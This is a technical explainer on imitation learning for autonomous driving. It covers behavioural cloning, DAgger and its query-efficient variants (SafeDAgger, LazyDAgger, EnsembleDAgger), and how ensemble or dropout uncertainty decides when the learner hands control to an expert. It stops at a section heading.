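# When a Learned Driver Should Ask for Help: Uncertainty, Risk and Expert Queries in Imitation Learning

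## Imitation learning, distribution shift and the measurement of uncertainty

Imitation learning builds a controller from examples of good behaviour. An expert, such as a human driver, performs the task while a computer records what the expert saw and did. A training procedure then adjusts a neural network, the learner, until its outputs resemble the expert's actions. Engineers choose this method when showing a task is easier than writing a formula for doing it well. In an early application to driving in the late 1980s, Pomerleau's ALVINN used a network with a single hidden layer to steer from a camera image and a range-finder reading.

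A car steered by a network trained on recordings of people driving on a ring road reaches roadworks where cones lead traffic across the old centre line. No recording contains cones, or a car on that side of the line. The network still outputs a steering angle, as it does for any image, with no indication of whether the angle is a guess. The car can act on the angle or make a query, which asks the expert either to give the right action for this one situation or to take control for a while. It must choose before anyone knows what the expert would do, so it needs a quantity that it can compute by itself and that tends to be high when its steering is likely to be wrong.

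### Behavioural cloning and the growth of errors

The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, treats driving as an ordinary prediction problem. Training uses recorded pairs of observation and expert action to minimise the average squared distance between the learner's action and the expert's. The method is old but still used. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes how current general-purpose robot policies come from the same procedure with larger datasets and more expressive networks.

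Ordinary prediction assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. Driving breaks this assumption because each steering action changes the next camera image. An expert keeps to the middle of the lane, so the recordings mostly show the road from there. If the learner drifts half a metre, it sees the road at an angle that few recordings contain, steers a little worse, and drifts further. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets. It includes the unfamiliar views caused by the learner's own drift, as well as roadworks, which would be there however well it drove.

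Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound on the damage from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose that a drive lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that in the situations the expert visits the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the drive is then at most Tε. After that mistake the learner may be in unfamiliar situations, about which ε promises nothing, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. There are at most T of those, which gives

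cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost can reach 10, even though the learner errs only once in a thousand steps on the expert's own path. Doubling the length of the drive raises this to 40. These are worst-case figures, but Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which expected mistakes also grow with the square of T when ε is small. In that example, a predictor learns from correct sequences and then has to use its own last output as its next input. For T = 100 and the same ε, it makes about 4.7 mistakes in expectation, roughly half the bound.

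### DAgger

As a remedy, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which lets the learner make its mistakes during training, when an expert is available to say what it should have done. The simplest version works as follows.

1. The expert drives, and the computer stores each state with the expert's action.
2. Training fits a first learner to this dataset.
3. The learner drives, and the computer stores every state it reaches, including the bad ones.
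4. The expert gives the right action for each of those states.
5. The new pairs join the old ones, and training fits a new learner to the whole collection.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the engineer keeps the learner that does best on a validation test. In a variant of step 3, the car takes the expert's action with probability β and the learner's with probability 1 − β at each time step, and β shrinks from round to round. This keeps an early, unskilled learner from filling the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach.

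The error rate ε now refers to the states that the learner itself visits, which changes the bound. Suppose the learner drives for t steps and the expert drives the rest. Giving the learner one more step adds cost only if its action differs from the expert's, which happens with average probability ε. The added cost is then at most u, the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause when the expert drives afterwards. Over T steps, the extra cost is therefore at most uTε. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, this is 0.1, compared with the 10 that cloning could incur.

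The comparison depends on several conditions. A value of u near 1 means that the expert can recover soon after a wrong action, as a driver can after a small drift. If one wrong action leads to a crash, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The theorem for DAgger also adds a constant that does not grow with T, requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not in general have. Finally, the figure of 0.1 assumes the same ε in both cases, but DAgger's learner has to match the expert over a wider range of situations, and a small network may match it less well.

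The experiments nevertheless clearly favoured DAgger. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert showed a simple linear controller how to steer on a floating track that the kart could fall off. Cloning did not improve with more laps from the expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of what to do right next to one.

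Step 4 of DAgger requires the expert to label every state the learner visits. The algorithm cannot identify the states the learner handled badly without the expert's actions for comparison. Its guarantee also concerns the average error over all the states on the learner's path, and it has no rule for leaving any of them out. One lap of the kart track yields about 1,000 states, so 20 rounds require about 20,000 expert labels for one track in a game. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that people are poor at this kind of labeling. A human driver steers by feeling how the car responds, and in DAgger the car mostly responds to the learner, so the labels get worse and the driver gets tired. A learner that queried the expert only where it was likely to be wrong would avoid most of this work.

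### How far the worst case applies

Theoretical work has since narrowed the gap between cloning and DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert and a learner that uses one policy at all time steps, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows linearly with the length of the task, and no interactive method can do better without further assumptions. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not worsen the cloned policy's performance relative to the expert's.

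The result depends on realisability, the assumption that some setting of the learner's network reproduces the expert exactly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) identifies this assumption as the main weakness. It reports a strong dependence on task length for cloning and a weaker one for DAgger, and attributes this to the learner's inability to represent the expert. Driving research often has that problem by design. In Zhang and Cho's simulator, the expert is a program with access to the full state of the road, while the learner gets one camera image.

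Steering raises a further difficulty because it is continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when the learner belongs to a class of simple, smooth policies, its errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert and the physical system are smooth and stable. One partial remedy is action chunking, which most large robot policies now use. They predict several actions from one observation and carry out some or all of them before observing again. Lazzati and colleagues found that chunking reduces compounding error, although a policy that simply acts on a slightly old observation often gets the same benefit. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding errors significantly affected the best chunk length only with the smallest dataset, which had 100 demonstrations.

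The factor of a hundred between 10 and 0.1 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular car. The car may still need help, because Foster and colleagues' result concerns training and use in the same environment, and better training on the ring road does not add cones to the recordings.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A driver's action can be hard to predict for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. For example, a learner that has never seen roadworks could be taught what to do there by demonstrations. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the expert's own behaviour or in the world, such as a human driver's drift of a few centimetres within the lane, and more recordings do not remove it. The line between the two depends on the model. If the car in front signals a turn and the camera is too coarse to show the indicator, the expert's braking looks like noise, but with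 a better camera the learner could predict it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, treat the division as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

If a learner can ask the expert for help, it matters a good deal which of the two kinds of uncertainty it measures. It learns something new by asking at the cones, whereas asking in the middle of an ordinary lane only gives it one more sample of the expert's wandering.

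Whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on where the data come from, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows with a small construction. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In another region, a hidden bit determines the label. More data from the first region, however much, leaves the uncertainty about the second at exactly one bit, while a single label from the second removes it. Similarly, another thousand laps of the ring road may teach the learned driver nothing about the cones, while one answer from the expert on the spot may resolve the uncertainty. Requests for help are valuable partly because they collect data from places that ordinary recording does not reach.

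Measuring the two separately takes several networks. Let M networks look at the same state, and let network m return a mean action μₘ and a variance σₘ² that describes how much it expects the expert to vary. Write μ̄ for the average of the means. The total variance then splits into two terms:

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

The mean of the ensemble members' variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of their means estimates the epistemic part. Many driving and robot learners train with squared error and return only a mean, so they provide no estimate of the aleatoric part. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) notes that the variance of the means then captures only epistemic uncertainty. This interpretation assumes that the expert has one main action in each situation. If a driver could equally well pass an obstacle on either side,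 the members may disagree for reasons unrelated to ignorance.

### Bayesian inference and two cheap substitutes

The justification for using several networks comes from Bayesian statistics. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training normally delivers one setting of the weights, w, but many others would fit the ring-road recordings about equally well and steer differently through the cones. Bayesian inference keeps all of them in play. It starts from a prior distribution p(w) and uses the data D to compute a posterior p(w | D), which favours the settings that explain the recordings. The prediction for action a in state s is an average over the posterior:

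p(a | s, D) = ∫ p(a | s, w) p(w | D) dw.

The more the plausible settings disagree about a state, the wider this distribution is. Nobody can compute the integral for networks of useful size, so engineers approximate it with a few samples.

The two common substitutes are deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and deep ensembles take more computation. To build an ensemble, the engineer trains several networks on the same task, each with different random starting weights and usually with the data in a different order. The spread of their outputs is the measure of uncertainty. An ensemble typically has five networks, which take five times the computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. During training, dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step. If the engineer leaves it on after training and runs the same image through the network many times,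 the answers vary because each pass uses a different random subset of units.

Gillis and Trappenberg report that ensembles generally outperform dropout in benchmarks, and they give a geometric reason. Separate training runs tend to end in separate regions of weight space and so find different solutions. Dropout's subnetworks all lie close to a single solution, so they resemble one another, and their predictions tend to vary too little far from the training data. This is a serious weakness at the roadworks, where the uncertainty signal matters most. Neither method draws true samples from the posterior, and how closely an ensemble approximates one is still disputed.

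### Five networks at the wheel

Suppose the car uses an ensemble of five networks and steering runs from −1 to 1. On an ordinary bend, the networks return 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.13. Their mean is 0.11. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.001, and dividing by five gives a variance of 0.0002. At the cones, the same networks return −0.30, 0.25, 0.10, −0.05 and 0.40. The mean is 0.08 and the variance is about 0.059, roughly 300 times as large.

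| Situation | Mean steering | Variance | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bend | 0.11 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | The car acts |
| Roadworks | 0.08 | 0.059 | 0.01 | The car asks |

The learner asks for help when the signal exceeds a threshold, and at a threshold of 0.01 only the roadworks trigger a query. The two means are almost equal, so a car that averaged its networks and ignored the spread would steer nearly the same way in both places, although at the roadworks some networks steer left and others right. Menda and colleagues call this variance the learner's doubt.

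Suppose each network also returned a variance of 0.004 for the expert's wandering within the lane. The total variance would be 0.0042 on the bend, nearly all of it aleatoric, and about 0.063 at the cones. A driver that asks for help when total variance exceeds 0.004 would then ask on the bend, even though it is a familiar road.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

The variance measures how far the networks' outputs are from one another. It does not measure their distance from the expert's action, which the car does not know. Suppose all five networks have learned to follow the white line, and the old white line is still visible at the cones. They might return the same five values as on the bend, with the same variance of 0.0002, while the right action is −0.30. The squared error of the mean is then about 0.17, and the car does not ask for help. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data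 Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures this failure with "wrong agreement", the share of comparisons between two ensemble members in which both give the same wrong answer.

Such agreement arises easily because the members have the same architecture and learn from the same recordings. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports an extreme case in networks for graph-structured data. The members started from different weights but converged to very similar functions, and they kept agreeing under distribution shift while their errors grew. Designs that use less computation add to the risk. The driving agent in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses several output heads on one shared encoder, which avoids most of the computation an ensemble needs.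 These heads can disagree only about information the encoder passes on, so if it discards the cones, every head misses them.

There is also good evidence that ensemble disagreement can rise under distribution shift. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles to predict El Niño in a climate model, and disagreement rose reliably along with the errors as the simulated climate warmed. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of brain-tumour images, disagreement among three networks rose by about 23% under severe brightness distortion and 31% under severe blur, while the confidence of a single network barely changed. However, an ensemble can still be overconfident when its disagreement rises. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested a deep ensemble on heavily corrupted photographs. Accuracy fell from 95% to 58% and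 disagreement rose almost fivefold, yet the average gap between the ensemble's confidence and its accuracy widened from under 1 percentage point to about 21.

Distance from the training data seems to explain part of the conflict. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) concerns networks that predict the results of an agent's actions. Their disagreement correlated with the actual error at 0.678 when the actions resembled those in the training data, but at only 0.027 when the actions were random. Blurred photographs still show familiar things, whereas roadworks that reverse the meaning of a white line may be closer to the random actions. This comparison is a guess, since none of these experiments involved a car.

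Even where disagreement ranks situations correctly, its size may be a poor estimate of the error. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a published five-member ensemble that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. Across a hundred steps, the spread ranked the errors with a rank correlation of 0.90, but only 4.6% of the errors fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated model. Part of the cause was specific to the released code, which gave every member the ensemble's average prediction as its next input and so kept the members from drifting apart. Young derives a more general reason from a simplified linear model, in which the variance among members grows with the square of the scale of their random starting weights, even when the data are the same.

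A threshold of 0.01 therefore has meaning only for the ensemble it was chosen for. An engineer has to set it by comparing the signal with real errors, preferably in situations as strange as those the car will meet. Even when the signal is low, all five networks may have made the same mistake. In robot-gated control, the machine decides when the expert takes over, usually by comparing such a signal with a threshold, so it may not request help when all the networks share a mistake. In human-gated control, a person watches the learner drive and decides when to take over, which can catch that mistake but requires constant attention.

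## SafeDAgger: predicting when the learner will disagree with the expert

Ensemble disagreement stays low when all the networks make the same mistake. The discrepancy, the distance between the learner's action and the expert's in the same situation, would reveal the mistake, but the car cannot compute it without asking the expert. Zhang and Cho proposed SafeDAgger in 2016 as a form of DAgger that needs fewer expert queries. It trains a second network to predict from the camera image whether the discrepancy will be large.

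### The safety classifier

In state s the camera delivers an image φ(s). The learner π turns the image into a steering angle between −1 and 1, and the expert π* would choose an angle of its own. Zhang and Cho measure the squared difference between the two:

ε(s) = ‖π(φ(s)) − π*(φ(s))‖².

This definition leaves out the learner's other decision, whether to brake. An engineer picks a threshold τ, and a state counts as unsafe if ε exceeds it, so "safe" means only that the learner steers much as the expert would. With τ = 0.0025, the value in the experiments, the two steering angles may differ by up to 0.05, or 2.5% of the full steering range. If the learner steers 0.11, the state is safe when the expert would steer 0.15 (ε = 0.0016) but unsafe when the expert would steer 0.17 (ε = 0.0036).

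Recorded drives already contain the expert's actions, so the computer can run the learner on the recorded images, calculate ε and mark each image y = 1 (safe) or y = 0 (unsafe). The safety classifier learns to predict these marks without seeing the expert's action. Its input is the output of the learner's last convolutional layer, in other words the visual features that the learner has already extracted for steering. Two fully connected layers turn them into a probability p that the state is safe. Training minimises the cross-entropy over N images,

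loss = −(1/N) Σ [yₙ log pₙ + (1 − yₙ) log(1 − pₙ)].

If a classifier gives an image p = 0.9, its loss is about 0.1 when the image is safe and about 2.3 when it is unsafe, so confident mistakes dominate the total loss.

SafeDAgger trains its classifier partly on images from expert drives that the learner never trains on. The learner may match the expert closely on its own training images, so those images alone could give the classifier few examples of errors.

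### The training loop

SafeDAgger puts the classifier inside DAgger's cycle of driving, labelling and retraining.

1. The expert drives and the computer records two datasets, one for the learner and one reserved for the classifier.
2. Training fits the learner to the first dataset, then fits the classifier to both.
3. The car drives. At every time step the learner steers if the classifier's output is "safe", and the expert steers if it is "unsafe".
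4. The computer keeps only the states flagged unsafe, together with the expert's actions, and adds them to the learner's dataset.
5. Training updates the learner on the enlarged dataset. It then updates the classifier, because the new learner makes different errors.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat. Unlike in DAgger, the expert controls the car in every state it labels. The takeovers also keep an early learner from crashing, so each drive can last longer and cover more of the road.

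Zhang and Cho argue that SafeDAgger inherits much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if τ rises gradually. Once τ exceeds every discrepancy, the learner drives all the time, as it does in DAgger with β = 0. But step 4 would then keep no states, so the argument covers who drives but not what the learner is trained on. In practice, they held τ fixed, and the expert's share of the driving still fell each round.

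### The experiment in TORCS

Zhang and Cho ran the test in TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator, with road surfaces redrawn to look like multi-lane highways. They collected training data on seven tracks, each with forty other cars, and tested on three other tracks. They chose τ from the distribution of errors so that roughly a fifth of the training examples would count as unsafe. After the first round of supervised learning, 77.7% of the examples had a discrepancy below τ. Three rounds of SafeDAgger then added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 examples.

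The learner trained only by supervised learning could not drive the test tracks reliably. When the classifier switched control to the expert as needed, the same learner completed its laps without damage. The expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After the third round of SafeDAgger, the learner drove perfectly without help.

Each condition had at most three laps on each of three tracks. Even if all nine laps were clean and independent, the failure rate could still be up to about 28% per lap at 95% confidence. About 22% of the training examples were unsafe, but on the test tracks the classifier handed control to the expert at most about half as often. Zhang and Cho don't report the classifier's miss rate, so we can't tell whether those tracks were easier or the classifier missed some of the disagreements.

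### What the comparison with DAgger measures

The DAgger learner improved more slowly than the SafeDAgger learner in both laps completed and damage. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, the 2017 conference version of the paper, Zhang and Cho let DAgger collect up to 390,000 labelled images in a round. They then drew 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 of them at random to keep the training sets equal in size. They count every collected image as a query, so DAgger makes up to 39 times as many queries as SafeDAgger.

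That ratio depends on the design of the baseline. A random draw does not use the labels, so DAgger could have made the draw first and then asked the expert for only the labels it used. The experiment compares two ways of selecting the same number of training labels, and selecting them with the classifier worked better. It does not show how well DAgger would have done with all the labels it had collected. The two methods also differed in who drove during data collection, so the advantage may come partly from the longer drives as well as the choice of states. Zhang and Cho suggest that the classifier creates a curriculum, in which the learner gets examples that suit its current level.

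The expert in these tests was a program that read ten variables, such as the distances to other cars, directly from the simulator. It labels images without human effort or fatigue, and it takes over within one control step, a thirtieth of a second. If each step yields one image, the 70,000 added examples amount to about 39 minutes of driving. The experiment did not measure human effort, so it does not show whether a person could supply those minutes in scattered fragments.

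### Disagreements that the classifier misses

Zhang and Cho give two reasons to expect the classifier to work where the learner does not. The classifier has its own training data, and its task is simpler. The learner must predict a precise steering angle for every image, while the classifier may only have to tell a crowded road from an empty one. In sample images, the trained classifier did seem to respond to other cars and to the start of sharp curves.

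A simple boundary is easier to learn, but it may reflect only the kinds of difficulty present in the recordings. A classifier trained on difficulties such as other cars and sharp curves may miss roadworks with cones. It also uses the learner's features, so it has the same weakness as several output heads on one shared encoder.

When the classifier wrongly classifies a state as safe, the learner drives through it, the expert gives no label and step 4 discards the image. The next round of training then contains no trace of the error unless the car drifts into a state that the classifier does flag. Daniel Seita (2020), in the blog post *safe dagger*, worries that the learner and the classifier train on nearly the same data as the rounds go on, and that the better the learner fits those data, the fewer unsafe examples remain to train the classifier. The reserved dataset slows this decline, but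 it contains only situations that the expert's own driving reached.

*SAFE* (2025) tested how well such classifiers carry over to new robot tasks. It trained small networks on the internal features of vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies that follow written instructions. The networks predict whether the robot will fail at its task, so they estimate risk instead of discrepancy. ROC-AUC is the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, and guessing gives 50%. In simulation, *SAFE*'s two versions averaged 81% to 82% on the tasks they had trained on and 77% to 78% on unseen ones.

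Early warnings transferred less well to new tasks. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the same kind of detector on only the first quarter of each run. In one combination of robot policy and benchmark, the score fell from 77.3% on familiar tasks to 58.9% on new ones, and in another only from 73.7% to 71.0%. They attribute the weakness to features that mix the appearance of the scene with the behaviour of the policy. SafeDAgger's classifier relies on similar features, although a new track differs less from the training tracks than a new manipulation task does from an old one.

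### Handing control to a person

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) tested SafeDAgger's switching rule with a human expert and a real robot arm that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth. The learner had trained on 20 demonstrations and did not learn further during the trials. It succeeded in 2 of 10 trials. In three of the failures, the classifier did not request help although the true discrepancy was large. In the other five, the robot ran out of its 15 permitted actions because the classifier kept ending the expert's takeovers too early.

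LazyDAgger keeps the rule for requesting help but changes the rule for returning control to the learner. While the person is in control, the computer knows both the person's action and the learner's proposed action, so it can calculate the true discrepancy instead of predicting it. It returns control only when the discrepancy falls below a second, lower threshold. The success rate rose to 8 in 10, and both remaining failures were missed requests for help. Most of SafeDAgger's failures in this test therefore came from returning control at the wrong time, which is easy to fix.

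Frequent switching has a cost of its own, because a person has to stop other work and understand the scene before helping. Hoque and colleagues express the burden as

burden = L × (number of switches) + (number of expert actions),

where L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Over the ten trials, SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 expert actions, and LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 actions. The second burden is smaller as soon as L exceeds 9/32, or about 0.28 of an action. For a scripted expert L is zero, and SafeDAgger's many short takeovers look like the better bargain.

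A human driver also needs warning before taking over. Zhang and Cho made one additional run, with no human participants, in which the classifier predicted the discrepancy one second ahead, and they observed a similar trend. They think this makes the method realistic to deploy. At 50 miles per hour, about the top speed for which they considered their control rate sufficient, a car travels 22 metres in a second. One second may be enough warning for a driver with hands on the wheel, but it is much less likely to be enough for one looking at a phone.

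### One threshold for every road

Even a perfect classifier would misjudge some situations, because the size of a disagreement does not determine how dangerous it is. A difference of 0.06 in steering on a wide, empty road is harmless, but ε is 0.0036 and the expert has to take over. Beside a lorry, a difference of 0.04 may cause a collision, but ε is only 0.0016 and the learner keeps control. Menda and colleagues criticise SafeDAgger for this, saying that a single τ is too cautious far from danger and too lax near it. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about a robot gripper, which can move loosely through free space but has to be precise when it grasps.

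Omitting the brake creates a worse case. Suppose the car ahead has stopped and the lanes on both sides are occupied. The scripted expert stays in its lane and brakes. A learner that stays in its lane without braking has a steering discrepancy of zero, so the training label remains "safe" until it hits the stopped car.

Results can also depend heavily on the chosen thresholds. In *TubeDAgger*, Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025) varied LazyDAgger's lower and upper thresholds on simulated control tasks. A learner balancing a double pendulum scored about 8,950 with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, but only about 270 with 2 and 5. A four-legged walker lost about a third of its score over the same range. Instead of measuring discrepancy, their own method computes a tube, before training, around the states the expert tends to pass through at each moment of the task. The expert takes over when the system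 strays too far from the tube's centre. This method was less sensitive to its threshold settings overall, although the loosest setting still halved the score on a single pendulum. It also requires a measure of how far into the task the system is, which is not readily available when driving through traffic.

### Selective SafeDAgger

*Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bicer, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2020) introduced Selective SafeDAgger, which keeps the discrepancy threshold but gives the classifier one safe class and six unsafe ones: left turns, right turns and straight driving, each at low or high speed. The discrepancy includes differences in both steering and speed, so a failure to slow down counts.

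At the start of each round, the computer tests the learner on recorded data and ranks the unsafe classes by how large and how common the learner's errors are. The expert then takes over mainly in the two classes where the learner does worst. It focuses on these classes because an error in one manoeuvre can cause trouble in the next, so correcting the first may fix both. The learner keeps driving in unsafe classes where its average error is below a set limit.

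The test ran in AirSim, a simulator with realistic graphics, and again used a scripted expert. Selective SafeDAgger and SafeDAgger each made 3,200 queries over ten rounds. More than 90% of the selective method's queries were for high-speed turns. On three unseen tracks, its average distance from the expert's action was 13%, 34% and 10% lower than SafeDAgger's.

Unlike Zhang and Cho, Bicer and colleagues compared the methods at an equal number of queries, but they measured closeness to the expert rather than crashes or completed laps. The gain also depends on letting the learner continue through some states that the classifier flagged as unsafe. In a simulator, this reserves labels for the manoeuvres that need them most. On a public road, the driver would have to take over at every flag, and the ranking could only decide which of the resulting examples to train on.

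## Asking when Bayesian doubt is high: DropoutDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and UAIL

SafeDAgger's single threshold allows the same error beside a lorry as on an empty road. Allowing less error near danger requires a measure of how close the danger is, which recordings do not supply. *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) uses the learner's own uncertainty as a substitute. The learner may keep control when its proposed actions agree, but the expert takes over when they vary widely, even if their average is right.

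### DropoutDAgger

The rule repeats four steps at every moment of the drive.

1. The computer runs the current observation through the network N times with dropout switched on, which gives N proposed actions.
2. The expert gives an action for the same situation.
3. The computer counts the share of proposals within a distance τ of the expert's action.
4. If this share is at least p, the car carries out the average of the proposals. Otherwise it carries out the expert's action.

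Suppose the steering values from the roadworks example are five dropout samples. The expert would steer 0.10 both on the bend and at the cones, with τ = 0.05 and p = 0.6. On the bend, all five proposals are within 0.05 of the expert's action, so the learner steers. At the cones, the proposals are −0.30, 0.25, 0.10, −0.05 and 0.40. Their average, 0.08, is within 0.05 of the expert's action, so the learner would steer if only the average were tested. But only one proposal in five is that close, a fraction below p, so the expert steers.

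Without dropout, the N proposals are identical, and the rule becomes SafeDAgger's, except that it uses the true discrepancy instead of a predicted one. If p = 0, the learner always drives and the expert only provides labels.

Step 2 requires the expert to label every state with an action, whoever is driving. DropoutDAgger makes practice safer, but Menda and colleagues say they were not trying to reduce queries.

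The first test of DropoutDAgger used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that scores points for the distance it covers. The expert was a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In each round, the learner's score when acting alone measured learning, and the joint score of learner and expert measured safety. Of the four methods that let the learner act during training (DropoutDAgger, DAgger, the true-discrepancy rule and a version in which the learner always acts), only DropoutDAgger kept the joint score at the expert's level. Its learner improved about as fast as the others. When the learner's observations contained noise that the expert's did not, every learner did worse, but DropoutDAgger's joint score stayed high.

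In the driving test, a simulated car moving at constant speed had to leave a square room 100 metres wide through a 20-metre exit. The expert knew the car's exact position, while the learner had 100 very noisy range readings. DropoutDAgger produced the best learner without lowering the joint score. The true-discrepancy rule was just as safe, but its learner improved less. With a lower τ or a higher p, the DropoutDAgger learner spent less time in control, and its progress fell to the level of cloning. A perfect joint score doesn't by itself show that the learner drives well, because an expert who never gives up control also achieves one.

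### EnsembleDAgger's two thresholds

A year later the same researchers replaced dropout with an ensemble and split the test in two. In EnsembleDAgger the learner acts only if

‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and doubt ≤ χ,

where ā is the mean of the networks' actions, a* is the expert's action, and the doubt is the variance of the networks' actions. If either condition fails, the expert acts.

With τ = 0.0025 and χ = 0.01, each condition catches an error that the other misses. At the cones, if the expert steers 0.10, the squared discrepancy of 0.0004 passes but the doubt of 0.059 fails. If instead all five networks follow the old white line and the right action is −0.30, the doubt of 0.0002 passes but the squared discrepancy of about 0.17 fails. An engineer can use the discrepancy rule or the doubt rule alone by making the other's threshold infinite.

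Menda and colleagues justify the doubt condition by observing that experts usually keep some distance from failure, so their recordings contain few states close to it. A state unlike any in the recordings is therefore more likely to be close to failure. The networks disagree more on states further from the recorded ones, so their disagreement can serve as a rough measure of danger when the system has no model of which states are dangerous.

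On the ring road this is plausible, since views from the edge of the carriageway are rare in the recordings and driving there is risky. The argument also implies that the permitted discrepancy should shrink smoothly as doubt grows. EnsembleDAgger instead permits a discrepancy of up to τ until doubt passes a threshold, and none beyond it. Menda and colleagues tried a limit inversely proportional to doubt, but settled on two fixed thresholds because they are easier to interpret. They left open how to choose them, which HG-DAgger tries to address by learning the doubt threshold from human takeovers.

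### The pendulum and HalfCheetah

The first experiment used an inverted pendulum, which a motor has to bring to rest at its balance point. Its state is an angle and a speed, so a plot can show every state in which a rule lets the learner act. The expert was a formula from control theory. The motor's force was limited, so even the expert could not recover from some states. The learner was an ensemble of ten networks.

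To compare the rules fairly, Menda and colleagues adjusted χ and τ before each episode so that each rule let the learner act in the same fraction of all states. Under the doubt rule these states lay around the labelled data, whereas under the discrepancy rule they were scattered and some lay in dangerous regions. An unskilled learner can agree with the expert by chance in some states, just as an ill-fitting curve still crosses the true one in places. The discrepancy in those states is zero, but one step later the learner and the expert could be far apart.

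The doubt rule also produced more informative data, because it let the learner move the pendulum to the edge of the familiar region before giving the expert control. Under the discrepancy rule, the learner rarely left the expert's usual path, so the new examples were not much more informative than those from behavior cloning.

A second version kept the thresholds fixed, as an engineer would have to in practice. Over six rounds and 30 repetitions, the doubt rule had no failures, though at 95% confidence this is still compatible with a failure in nearly one run in ten. The discrepancy rule failed at both settings tested, and the stricter setting reduced failures but slowed learning.

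HalfCheetah was a harder test, with 18 observed quantities and six motors. Menda and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks for seven epochs, adding one episode of up to 100 steps in each epoch. They tried five values of the doubt threshold χ alone, five of the discrepancy threshold τ alone and five pairs, and repeated every setting 100 times. For any given loss in the joint score, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule did. The combined rule always raised the joint score, because it is stricter than either part, but it produced a slightly better learner than doubt alone at only one of the five pairs.

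These comparisons gave the discrepancy rule the expert's true action, whereas SafeDAgger would have had to predict the discrepancy, so the doubt rule's advantage is not due to a poor classifier. However, HalfCheetah does not define failure, and the joint score only suggests how well a method would avoid it. Both tasks also suit the assumption about experts, as Menda and colleagues acknowledge.

### Ensembles against dropout

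Menda and colleagues based the change from dropout to ensembles on a small comparison. They fitted the curve sin(πx) + 0.2 sin(4πx) to eight noiseless points and used a Gaussian process as the reference. A Gaussian process computes a Bayesian distribution over possible curves but needs too much computation for large datasets. Between the points, the uncertainty bands of a ten-network ensemble looked more like the reference than a dropout network's did. The ensemble trained for 300 passes through the data and the dropout network for 2,400. The researchers judged the match by eye and rescaled all the bands to the same total width, so the comparison covers only the bands' shape.

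A much larger test supports the choice. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, trained steering networks on images of sunny roads in a simulator. They collected 265 failures, in which the car left the road, by changing the weather and light or using deliberately flawed networks. An alarm went off when uncertainty rose above a level set during normal driving.

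| Method | Failures caught | Alarms that were right | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble, 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |

The figures are averages over warnings given one, two and three seconds before the failure. Dropout caught nearly as many failures but raised far more false alarms, and more passes did not help. Dropout is usually faster, but here 32 passes took longer than five networks running in parallel. Grewal and colleagues picked each method's best alarm level from these same results, which makes all the methods look better than they are. They also tested only prediction, and nobody took over when an alarm went off.

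### What the expert has to supply
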